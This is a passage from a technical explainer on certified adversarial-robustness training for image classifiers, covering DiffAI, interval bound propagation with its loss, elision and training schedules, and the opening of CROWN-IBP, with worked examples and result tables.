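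The difference between the domains was much larger. Checking 2,000 test images took 0.09 seconds with Box and 40 seconds with hSwitch. The hybrid domain was more than 400 times slower, so training a network of this size with it would have been impractical, even though verifying the network was easy.

Mirman and colleagues also trained a residual network, ResNet-18, with about 500,000 neurons in 93 seconds per pass, and a convolutional network with about as many neurons and 65 million weights in 142 seconds. They quoted 1,685 seconds for a residual network of about 107,000 neurons trained with an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method, but they had not rerun that method on their own hardware, so the comparison is rough. They described their networks as the largest verifiable ones to date and listed better provability for deeper networks as future work.

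### When training with Box failed

Mirman and colleagues trained a fully connected network at ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Its standard error was 5.4% with ordinary training and 91.4% with Box. The Box result is slightly worse than the roughly 90% error of a network that assigns every image to the same one of the ten classes, so training had probably collapsed to something close to that. Such a network is useless as a classifier but easy to prove robust, since its answer never changes.

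With hSmooth in place of Box, the standard error was 15.6%. Training took 4,316 seconds, about seven times as long as with Box (608 seconds) and 36 times as long as ordinary training. Mirman and colleagues called the failure of Box unexpected and very rare, and described training with hSmooth as slow but reliable. But zSwitch certified only 21.0% of the test images for the hSmooth-trained network, a verified error of 79.0%.

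One failed run is too little evidence to tell how often Box training fails, but it is consistent with the known weakness of interval bounds. If the bounds are very wide at the start of training, the robust term can push the weights toward zero before the network has learned to tell the classes apart. The hybrid domain lessens the problem by starting from tighter bounds, but it makes training slower. Gowal and colleagues later kept the Box domain and changed the loss and the training schedule instead.

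## IBP: the training recipe

Gowal and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, posted their paper on interval bound propagation (IBP) in October 2018. IBP uses the same bound as DiffAI's Box domain, but they changed the treatment of the last layer and the loss function, and introduced the attacker gradually during training.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) presented the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, under a new title, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They kept the method section from the last revision of the original paper but changed the emphasis. In the original abstract, they credit careful implementation of a simple bound. In the conference version, they list the training schedule among their contributions and warn that naive use of the bound leads to a difficult optimisation problem and unstable results. They also state, contrary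 to the conclusions of earlier work, that tight verified results do not require tighter relaxations such as DiffAI's zonotopes. The largest network's fully connected hidden layer grew from 200 units in an early version of the paper to 512 in the ICCV version.

### Elision of the last layer

The interval rule computes limits for each logit, then subtracts the upper limit of a wrong logit from the lower limit of the true one. No ReLU comes between the last layer and the subtraction, so these two linear operations can be combined into one. Gowal and colleagues combine them before computing any limits and call this step elision of the last layer.

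Let $h$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let $c$ and $r$ be the centre and radius of the box that contains them. If $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weights leading to the true logit and to the logit of class $j$, and $b_y$ and $b_j$ are the biases, the margin is

$$m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot h + b_y - b_j.$$

Bounding the two logits separately gives

$$\underline{m}_j^{\text{separate}} = (w_y - w_j)\cdot c + b_y - b_j - (|w_y| + |w_j|)\cdot r,$$

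and bounding the merged expression gives

$$\underline{m}_j^{\text{elided}} = (w_y - w_j)\cdot c + b_y - b_j - |w_y - w_j|\cdot r.$$

The two bounds differ only in the factor multiplying each neuron's radius. The elided bound is never looser than the separate one, because $|a - b| \le |a| + |b|$ for any two numbers and no radius is negative. When a neuron's two weights have the same sign, elision raises the bound by twice the smaller absolute weight times the neuron's radius; when the signs are opposite, that neuron contributes no improvement.

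The elided bound is also exact for the box it starts from, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each coordinate is at whichever end of its interval gives the lower value. Any remaining looseness comes from the earlier layers.

In the example network, h₁ lies in [0.4, 1.2] and h₂ in [0, 0.6], so the centre is (0.8, 0.3) and the radius is (0.4, 0.3). The true logit has weights (2, 0) and the other logit has weights (1, 1). At the centre the margin is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

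- With separate logits, the term to subtract is (2 + 1) × 0.4 + (0 + 1) × 0.3 = 1.5, and the bound is −1.0.
- With elision, it is 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the bound is −0.2.

The gain of 0.8 comes entirely from h₁, which has a positive weight in both logits. With elision, h₁ can no longer be 0.4 in one logit and 1.2 in the other. Elision still permits h₁ = 0.4 together with h₂ = 0.6, which no allowed input produces. This accounts for the remaining gap of 0.4 to the true minimum of 0.2.

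The zonotope with the zBox rule also gave −0.2 on this network. Elision gives the same number without tracking any error terms, because only one hidden layer comes before the logits here. In a deeper network the zonotope would usually give a tighter bound, since it can cancel shared terms at every layer, while elision cancels them only at the last.

### Worst-case logits and the loss

Gowal and colleagues build their loss from what they call the worst-case logits. In this vector the true class has the lower limit of its logit, and every other class has its upper limit:

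$$\hat{z}_y = \underline{z}_y, \qquad \hat{z}_j = \overline{z}_j \;\text{ for } j \ne y.$$

In the example network without elision, the worst-case logits are 0.8 for the true class and 1.8 for the other. Worst-case logits can be a combination that no real input produces, as they are in this example.

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it can use the elided bounds directly. The true class gets the value 0 and each wrong class gets its margin bound with the sign reversed. The cross-entropy on this vector is

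$$\ell(\hat{z}, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big),$$

which, by the inequality that Wong and Kolter proved, is at least as large as the cross-entropy any allowed perturbation can cause. With more than two classes it is usually too large even if every margin bound is exact. The sum effectively lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each wrong class, whereas a real attacker has to choose one.

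The full loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropy on the ordinary logits $z$ and the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat{z}, y).$$

The weight κ (kappa) sets how much the unaltered image contributes to the training loss. At κ = 1 this is ordinary training, and at κ = 0 the loss depends only on the bound.

For the example input, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.4375. With elision, the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits is log(1 + e^0.2) = 0.798. At κ = 1/2, the loss is 0.5 × 0.4375 + 0.5 × 0.798, or about 0.62. Without elision, the worst-case cross-entropy would be 1.31 and the loss 0.88.

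The total of 0.62 is slightly above the true worst-case cross-entropy of 0.60, but this is not guaranteed, since the total would be only 0.52 if the margin bound were exact. Only the loss term on the worst-case logits certifies anything.

### The difference from DiffAI's loss

DiffAI adds a softplus of the worst margin bound, weighted by 0.1, to the ordinary loss. With two classes, softplus and cross-entropy are the same function of the margin bound, so in the example network DiffAI and IBP differ only in elision and in how they weight the loss terms.

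The weights alone make a large difference. With Box, the gradient of DiffAI's ordinary term with respect to the ordinary margin is about five times as large as the gradient of its robust term with respect to the margin bound. In IBP at κ = 1/2, the robust gradient is about 1.6 times as large as the ordinary one, even though elision has made the bound less pessimistic. IBP therefore gives much more emphasis to proving robustness on this input.

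With more classes, the shape of the loss matters too. Gowal and colleagues compared cross-entropy with softplus and hinge losses applied to each wrong class separately. A hinge loss stops penalising a class once its margin passes a fixed threshold. Gowal and colleagues attribute the softplus loss to DiffAI and to Dvijotham and colleagues, but DiffAI applies softplus only to the wrong class with the lowest margin bound, so the comparison does not test DiffAI's exact loss.

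Suppose an image has nine wrong classes, and one has a margin bound of −5 while the other eight have bounds of 2. The analysis has already ruled out those eight, so only the first class still prevents a proof. With separate softplus losses, almost half of the total gradient would come from the eight classes already ruled out. With cross-entropy, about 99% would come from the class that prevents the proof, because all the classes share one sum inside the logarithm. If all nine bounds were very low, cross-entropy would divide a total gradient of about 1 among them, whereas the gradients of the separate losses would add up to about 9. Gowal and colleagues do not explain why cross-entropy worked better, but this behaviour may be part of the reason.

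### Why the attacker has to arrive slowly

At the start of training, interval bounds are far too wide to guide the weights. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs commonly starts with random weights whose standard deviation is 1/16. The absolute weights leading to one neuron then add up to about 25, so if all the inputs have the same radius, the layer multiplies it by about 25, while the ordinary values of the neurons stay at roughly the same scale. An unstable ReLU cuts off the negative part of an interval, often about half of it, but the next layer widens the result again.

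*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a square that rotates by 45 degrees. The upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. After eight rotations, each applied to the previous box, every point would be back where it began, but the box would be 16 times as wide as the original square.

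Bounds this wide can push the weights toward zero. Gowal and colleagues guard against this with a curriculum, which makes the task harder as training goes on. Training starts at ε = 0 and κ = 1. After a warm-up period, ε rises linearly to its training value while κ falls linearly to its final value. Both then stay constant.

At ε = 0 the box is a single point, so the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for any κ. As the box grows, the robust term gradually moves away from the ordinary loss. This smooth start depends on using cross-entropy in both terms.

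The example network shows what the ramp does to a single input. The true minimum margin is 0.6 − 2ε, the elided bound is 0.6 − 4ε, and the bound without elision is 0.6 − 8ε. If the weights stayed fixed while ε rose to 0.2 and κ fell to 1/2, the elided loss would change as follows:

| Stage of the ramp | ε | κ | Margin bound | Cross-entropy on worst-case logits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
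| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Halfway | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| End | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The elided bound proves this input robust until ε reaches 0.15, and the separate bound only until 0.075. In real training the weights change as ε grows, so training can narrow the intervals before the bounds on most images become too loose to be useful.

Gowal and colleagues call the slow rise of ε necessary. They found that lowering κ slowly gives a better balance, with higher accuracy on unaltered images. In an early version of the paper, they add that they had not particularly tuned κ's final value of 1/2.

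Gowal and colleagues found that training with a larger radius than the one used in testing makes robustness carry over better to new images. An upper bound on the loss over the larger ball also holds over the smaller one, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. The extra radius leaves some slack on the training images, which helps when the bounds on test images are slightly worse. However, the network is also trained to resist changes that the test will not include, and this can raise its standard error.

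On MNIST, the networks with the lowest verified error were trained at radii well above the test radius. The best network at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best ones at 0.2 and 0.3 were both trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Gowal and colleagues set the training radius 10% above the test radius, so they trained at 8.8/255 for a test radius of 8/255.

### The schedules

Appendix A of the paper gives the settings for each data set. Every run used the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and divided that rate by ten twice during training.

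| Data set | Epochs | Steps | Warm-up steps | Ramp steps | Learning rate cuts at steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 and 25,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 |
| SVHN | 2,200 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 160 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 and 180,000 |

The ramp to the full radius takes a sixth of training on MNIST and half on the other data sets. It always ends before the first learning-rate cut, so the network trains at the full radius while its weights can still change quickly.

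The batch size (images per step) was 100 on MNIST, 1,600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,024 on ImageNet. The appendix gives 50 for SVHN, which is probably a mistake. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so 100,000 steps of 50 images would make only 68 epochs, whereas steps of 1,600 would make about 2,200.

In the main text, Gowal and colleagues recommend a final κ of 1/2 on all four data sets, but according to the appendix they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result. For some of the published networks, the weight on the ordinary loss may therefore have fallen to zero by the end of the ramp.

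Gowal and colleagues added the long CIFAR-10 schedule in a later version of the paper. An early version describes 350 epochs with batches of 50, a warm-up of 10,000 steps and a ramp of 150,000. The later appendix reports that training with the same number of epochs and batch size gave a verified error of 71.70% at ε = 8/255. The 3,200-epoch schedule reduced this to 67.96% but processed about nine times as many images. On SVHN, a run about a ninth as long came within one percentage point of the full schedule's verified error.

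The MNIST networks trained on one graphics processor, but the others used 32 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning. Interval bounds take little compute per step, so part of the recipe was to train for many more steps with much larger batches.

It is less certain how far the schedules can change without spoiling the result. Gowal and colleagues trained the large network on MNIST ten times at ε = 0.3 and got consistent results. When Morawiecki and colleagues reimplemented IBP and raised ε 2.5 times as fast, the small network failed to converge on MNIST at ε = 0.4. It converged at that speed when they penalized the width of the intervals in every layer. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute IBP's instability to loose bounds at the start of training.

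### What each change contributed

In Appendix C, Gowal and colleagues report an ablation study, in which they removed parts of the recipe to see how much each one mattered. They used MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to push the method to its limit, and trained every combination ten times on three networks. The small network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. The medium network has four and two, and the large one has five and one, with far more units. The table gives the median verified error, computed from the interval bound alone:

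| Network | Softplus | Softplus with elision | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with elision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

All of these runs used the schedule for ε, which mattered most by a wide margin. Without it, no network trained successfully, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are ones, so that network presumably answered "one" to every image. DiffAI's failed run on Fashion-MNIST ended in much the same way. The ablation covers only one large radius, though, and skipping the schedule might do less damage at ε = 0.1, where the input intervals are a quarter as wide.

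The next change was to replace softplus with cross-entropy. Without elision, this lowered the median error by 4.42 points on the small network, 2.14 on the medium one and 1.93 on the large one. On the medium and large networks, the middle half of the cross-entropy runs did not overlap with that of the softplus runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gowal and colleagues claim that cross-entropy beats both softplus and hinge losses on every data set and network size, and cite this appendix as evidence. The appendix has results only for MNIST, and none for the hinge loss.

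Elision helped least. With softplus, it added 3.88 points on the small network but less than 0.3 on the others. With cross-entropy, it added 0.73 points on the small network, 0.08 on the medium one and 0.06 on the large one, and the last two gains are well within the variation between runs. In a separate test of the small network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, elision improved verified accuracy by 0.53 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.42, averaged over 32 runs.

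These differences measure only the effect of using elision during training. Gowal and colleagues used elision when they tested every network, including those trained without it, so the table doesn't show any benefit from a tighter bound at test time. They also say that elision makes results more consistent from run to run. That holds for the medium and large networks, but the small network's results varied slightly more with elision.

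No run in the study isolates the effect of κ, or of the heavier weight that IBP gives to the robust loss compared with DiffAI. The only evidence for lowering κ gradually is therefore Gowal and colleagues' report that it worked better for them.

With both cross-entropy and elision, moving from the small network to the large one lowered the median verified error from 24.94% to 16.33%. This 8.61-point drop is larger than the combined effect of cross-entropy and elision on any of the three networks. Elision helped less on bigger networks, which Gowal and colleagues take as a sign that a network with spare capacity can adapt its weights until even a crude bound is tight.

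## IBP: what the 2018–2019 experiments showed

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with ordinary training, adversarial training against PGD, and a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method from *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). Networks trained with the crude interval bound had the lowest verified error on most data sets and radii. However, one of the headline results depended on an extra training loss that the paper does not mention.

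### One verifier for every network

The small network has 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000 and the large one 230,000. The CIFAR-10 version of the large network has 17 million parameters. The small and medium networks are copies of two that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had used. Gowal and colleagues could not scale that group's method to the large network, so they had one more size to choose from for IBP.

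In the MNIST experiments, each network was trained at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested at radii from 0 to 0.45. The reported result for each test radius is from the best network at that radius. The radii were 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN. Testing covered all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and all 26,000 in SVHN.

Gowal and colleagues attacked these networks with 200-step PGD and verified them with the time-limited MIP solver and its linear-programming fallback. MIP verification represents the network with linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU, recording whether its input is above or below zero. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is linear and the lowest margin is easy to find, but the number of combinations makes the problem hard. If the solver finishes, it has either proved the image robust or found a successful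 attack.

Using the same verifier for every network matters because a network trained on one bound is often hard to verify with another. Raghunathan and colleagues had seen this with their own network and Wong and Kolter's, and Zhang and colleagues later saw it when they checked IBP-trained networks with linear relaxations. Checking every network with the interval bound would have favoured IBP, and checking each network with its own training bound would have mixed differences in robustness with differences in how tight the bounds were. An exact solver doesn't favour any training method, as long as it finishes.

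The solver usually finished on small networks with certified training. For the small network trained with Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method, it timed out on 3 of the 10,000 MNIST images at a perturbation radius of 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3, so the verified error at 0.3 is at most 0.58 percentage points too high. On the networks trained against PGD, the solver could not prove anything useful in the time allowed, and Gowal and colleagues give no verified error for them.

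### Verified error

For each setting, the table compares IBP with the best earlier result in Gowal and colleagues' main comparison. The last two columns show the results Gowal and colleagues got when they retrained Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method and tested it with the same attack and verifier as IBP.

| Data set and radius | Best earlier verified error | IBP, verified | Retrained Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, verified | Same network, PGD error |
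|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 2.23% | 3.01% | 2.89% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 10.21% (Xiao and colleagues) | 4.48% | 7.27% | 6.93% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% (Xiao and colleagues) | 8.05% | 26.92% | 26.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 49.98% | 49.96% | 45.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 67.96% | 79.21% | 78.14% |
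| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% (Dvijotham and colleagues) | 37.60% | 37.96% | 32.41% |

Most of the earlier results were computed with each method's own bound, which can overstate the error. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had published a verified error of 43.10%, but the retrained network had 26.92% under the MIP solver. The two networks have similar error rates on unperturbed images, 14.87% and 13.52%, so most of the difference probably comes from the verifier. Without the retraining, IBP's lead over this method would have looked almost twice as large as it was.

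At all three MNIST radii and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD alone fooled the retrained network on more images than the solver left unproven for the IBP network. A successful attack shows that a network is not robust on that image, regardless of the verifier. IBP's remaining lead in these settings therefore reflects a more robust network, not just one that is easier to verify.

The comparison with Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) is less clear. They trained networks to have few unstable ReLUs, which leaves a MIP solver fewer combinations to search, and they also used an exact solver. On MNIST at 0.3, their network had a PGD error of 7.95% and a verified error of 19.32%, compared with 6.12% and 8.05% for IBP. Each network's true worst-case error lies between its two figures, so theirs could be almost as low as that of the IBP network or more than ten points higher. IBP's clear advantage here is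 that the solver could prove more of its network's robustness.

Network size explains only part of the results. The next table gives IBP's verified error under the MIP solver for each size, along with the errors Wong, Schmidt and colleagues published for the two sizes where both methods have results. The published errors come from their own bound, not the MIP solver, so they are somewhat too high for a strict comparison.

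| Data set and radius | Small, IBP | Small, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | Medium, IBP | Medium, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | Large, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.97% | 4.48% | 2.23% | 3.67% | 2.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.25% | 43.10% | 9.74% | 45.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.43% | 52.75% | 54.78% | 46.59% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 79.25% | 72.33% | 83.43% | 67.96% |

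At the larger radii, IBP had lower error than Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method on networks of the same size. Going from the small to the medium network also lowered IBP's error in every row, but raised their method's error at the larger radius on both data sets.

### Where IBP did not win

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, IBP did worse than the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. With the medium network, IBP had a verified error of 54.78%, against 46.59% for their method, and even the large IBP network did not reach their best result of 46.11%. Gowal and colleagues report that, in their experience, the slower method works better at small radii. This is probably because a small ball makes few ReLUs unstable, so the linear relaxation is nearly exact, while the interval rule still loses precision at every layer.

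Gowal and colleagues retrained the slower method and got 49.96% at this radius, practically the same as IBP. But even with an exact verifier, that is more than three points worse than the published result for the medium network. They write that their reruns of other methods closely match or beat the published results, but this one does not. The published 46.11% is the fairer figure to compare with IBP.

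On SVHN, Dvijotham and colleagues' error of 37.56% is effectively tied with IBP's 37.60%, a difference of about ten images out of 26,000. They did not use an exact solver, so their network's true error may be lower.

### The missing PGD loss

Zhang and colleagues corrected the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in a footnote to their own results. Gowal and colleagues had told them directly that the result required an additional adversarial training loss based on PGD. Without that loss, the verified error rose from 67.96% to 72.91% with the MIP and linear-programming verifier, and from 68.44% to 73.52% with the interval bound. Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth co-wrote both the IBP paper and the paper with the footnote, so there is little reason to doubt the correction.

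The original figure is still valid for the network it describes, because the verifier's proofs do not depend on how the network was trained. The correction concerns how the result was produced. Training with the loss printed in the IBP paper would have given a result about five points worse.

Those five points are almost half of the improvement over the earlier 78.22%. The corrected 72.91% is still 5.31 points better and is below the retrained network's 78.14% PGD error, so IBP still outperforms Wong, Schmidt and colleagues at this radius. Zhang and colleagues trained the large network with IBP themselves and got interval verified errors between 70.81% and 72.68%, depending on how they scheduled κ, which supports the same conclusion.

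On the corrected figure, IBP no longer has a clear lead over the method of Dvijotham and colleagues, which trains a second network to tighten the bounds. They had reported an error of 73.33% at a radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255, and as low as 70.79% in their comparison of verifiers. Their slightly smaller radius made the task easier, but probably by only about a percentage point, judging by how fast IBP's error rises between 2/255 and 8/255, so the two methods are roughly level.

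The correction also casts doubt on the benefit of size at this radius. The small and medium IBP networks had verified errors of 72.93% and 72.33%, about the same as the large network without the PGD loss. The footnote covers only the large network's result, not how Gowal and colleagues trained the other two. If they trained those without the extra loss, the large network gained nothing from its size. The footnote does not apply to the MNIST, SVHN or ImageNet results.

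### The price in ordinary accuracy

Certified training made the networks worse at classifying unaltered images, much more so on colour photographs than on digits. The standard errors of the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained were as follows:

| Data set and radius | Ordinary training | Against PGD | Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 0.59% | 1.08% | 1.06% |
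| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 0.70% | 13.52% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 15.54% | 36.01% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 20.33% | 71.03% | 50.51% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5.13% | 6.18% | 18.10% | 14.82% |

IBP had a lower error on unaltered test images than the other certified method in every row. On MNIST at 0.3 the difference is nearly twelve percentage points, even though the IBP network was trained at the larger radius of 0.4. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the IBP network, which was trained with the extra PGD loss, misclassified 50.51% of the unaltered images, three times as many as the ordinary network.

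The appendix of the IBP paper compares IBP with *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), another method for certified training. It reports that on CIFAR-10 at about 2/255, the medium MixTrain network had a higher verified error than the medium IBP network (58.4% against 54.78%) but a much lower standard error (22.1% against 37.28%). Which network is better depends on the use, so verified error alone is not enough to choose between them.

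Adversarially trained networks also usually withstood attacks better than IBP networks. On MNIST at 0.3, the network trained against PGD had a PGD error of 3.73%, compared with 6.12% for the IBP network; on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the errors were 42.01% and 45.09%. However, adversarial training provided no guarantee. The adversarially trained MNIST network had no useful verified error, so its true worst-case error is known only to be at least 3.73%.

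CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was the exception, with a PGD error of 65.23% for IBP and 75.95% for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues point out that IBP's advantage holds only for the network sizes they tried. Under a 20-step attack, the best known adversarially trained network had an error of 52.96%, and their IBP network had 60.1%. The extra PGD loss may also have helped the IBP network here, because that loss is a form of adversarial training.

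### Why DiffAI's figures were hard to compare

DiffAI's results are missing from the main comparison, although its Box domain gives the same interval bound. Gowal and colleagues explain in Appendix D that Mirman and colleagues had measured the radius after normalising the images. Normalisation subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is roughly 0.25, so a change of 0.03 in a normalised pixel corresponds to less than 0.01 in the original.

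Mirman and colleagues confirmed that DiffAI's radii of 0.03 and 0.007 were measured after normalisation and correspond to about 2/255 and 1/510 before it. But Dvijotham and colleagues' radius of 0.03 means 7.65/255. A reader who took the two radii of 0.03 to be equal would have thought DiffAI resisted changes nearly four times as large as it did.

At about 2/255, IBP's small network had a verified error of 56.43%, while the best comparable DiffAI network had 64.8%. For the medium network, the errors were 54.78% and 75.8%. The DiffAI figures come from 500 images, so each has a sampling error of about two points, which is too small to explain these gaps.

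For MNIST, the appendix lists DiffAI's results at 0.1 and 0.3 without any conversion. Taken at face value, DiffAI's best verified errors were 3.4% and 18.0%, slightly better than the 3.67% and 19.32% that the IBP paper gives as the previous best. At 0.3, IBP's 8.05% is far lower than either earlier result. At 0.1, IBP's 2.23% is too close to DiffAI's 3.4% for a sample of 500 images to show which method is better.

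### Training time and ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues timed one pass over the MNIST training set with the small network on a single graphics processor. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues' method took two minutes, about 34 times as long as IBP, even with random projections, an approximation they had introduced to speed it up.

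The best IBP results took more computation than the time per pass suggests, because the CIFAR-10 training schedule was so long. That schedule was practical because each step was fast, and Gowal and colleagues list larger networks, larger batches and a wider search over settings among the benefits of a bound that is quick to compute. Part of IBP's advantage therefore comes from using the saved time for more training.

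To show how far IBP scales, the researchers trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden units and 8 million parameters on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The radius was 1/255, a single brightness step. An exact solver would have been too slow for a network this large, so the verified error comes from the interval bound.

| Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
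|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
| Against PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

IBP proved about 613 of the 10,000 ImageNet validation images robust. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get about ten, a verified error of 99.9%, because it is right for one image in a thousand. Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier meaningful guarantee on ImageNet.

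The network is a very weak classifier. It labelled only 16% of the unaltered images correctly, while the adversarially trained network labelled 30% correctly even under attack. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks are far more accurate. The experiment shows little more than that interval training can run at this scale without producing a network that gives every image the same label.

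### How tight the interval bound became

To find out how loose the interval bound was on IBP-trained networks, Gowal and colleagues computed each network's verified error twice, once from the interval bound alone and once with the MIP solver. The first column shows the networks' PGD errors.

| Data set and radius | PGD error | Verified error, MIP | Verified error, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
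| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% |

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the solver proved 9,195 images robust and the interval bound proved 9,179, only 16 fewer. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's main claim, that training can change the weights until the crude interval bound is nearly as good as an exact one.

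Agreement was much weaker on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the interval bound failed to prove 590 of the 5,002 cases the solver proved. The gap on MNIST was also widest at the smallest radius. Gowal and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. Perhaps the intervals at a small radius are already narrow enough for many proofs to succeed, so the loss does less to tighten them.

Solver timeouts could also explain part of the pattern. Each image on which the solver times out counts as an error, which moves the MIP figure toward the interval figure and makes the interval bound look tighter than it is. Timeouts are more likely at large radii because more ReLUs are unstable. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, 454 images withstood PGD but were not proven robust by the solver. For each of them, either the solver timed out or an attack exists that PGD did not find. The split is unknown because the paper gives timeout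 counts only for a network trained with the rival method. The interval bound therefore overstated the true error by between 0.13 and 4.67 points at 0.4, and by between 0.69 and 0.81 points at 0.1, where PGD and the solver nearly agree.

PGD misses some attacks. Exhaustive search found one it had missed, which made a medium network trained with IBP at 0.1 classify an "eight" as a "two". Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around that image and found the successful attack in one corner of the ball. Unless PGD's steps become small enough, it bounces between the edges of the ball and misses the corner. Over much of the ball, the gradient also didn't point toward that corner.

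Gowal and colleagues used a toy experiment to show the bound tightening during training. They drew 13 random points in a square, assigned five to one class and the rest to the other, and trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units at a radius of 0.08. Because the network had only two inputs and two logits, they could sample the ball around a training point densely, plot the resulting logits, and draw the interval box around them. At the start, the box was far larger than the set of logits it enclosed. After 200 steps it was smaller, and after 800 it fitted much more closely. The plots are only an illustration, since they follow one point in a very small network.

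The filters in the first convolutional layer suggest how a network can manage this. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the filter weights of IBP-trained networks are largely near zero, much more so than in ordinary networks. A filter with few sizeable weights widens the intervals less. Two neurons that take input from different pixels also vary independently, so a box loses no precision by ignoring the dependence between neurons.

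Such weights leave a network less able to represent fine distinctions. Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, which makes larger networks preferable. However, the intervals in larger networks can explode at the start of training. For deeper and wider networks, they suggest combining IBP with a tighter but slower relaxation early in training.

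## CROWN-IBP: how the interval and linear bounds are combined

CROWN-IBP is the kind of combination that Gowal and colleagues suggested. Zhang and five co-authors posted the first version in June 2019. Gowal and Stanforth, from the IBP paper, joined them for the revised version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020.

In the abstract of the published paper, Zhang and colleagues write that interval bounds are very loose at the beginning of training, which can make IBP unstable, while linear relaxations such as Wong and Kolter's are tighter from the start but can make training hundreds of times slower. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons, where a linear method does most of its computation, and a linear relaxation only for the final margins. During training, the weight in the loss shifts from the linear bound to the interval bound.

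### Two straight lines around a ReLU

The linear bound comes from an earlier paper that Huan Zhang also led. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method for certifying finished networks that encloses every activation function between two straight lines. It also works for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, but certified training mostly uses ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the lines are

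$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

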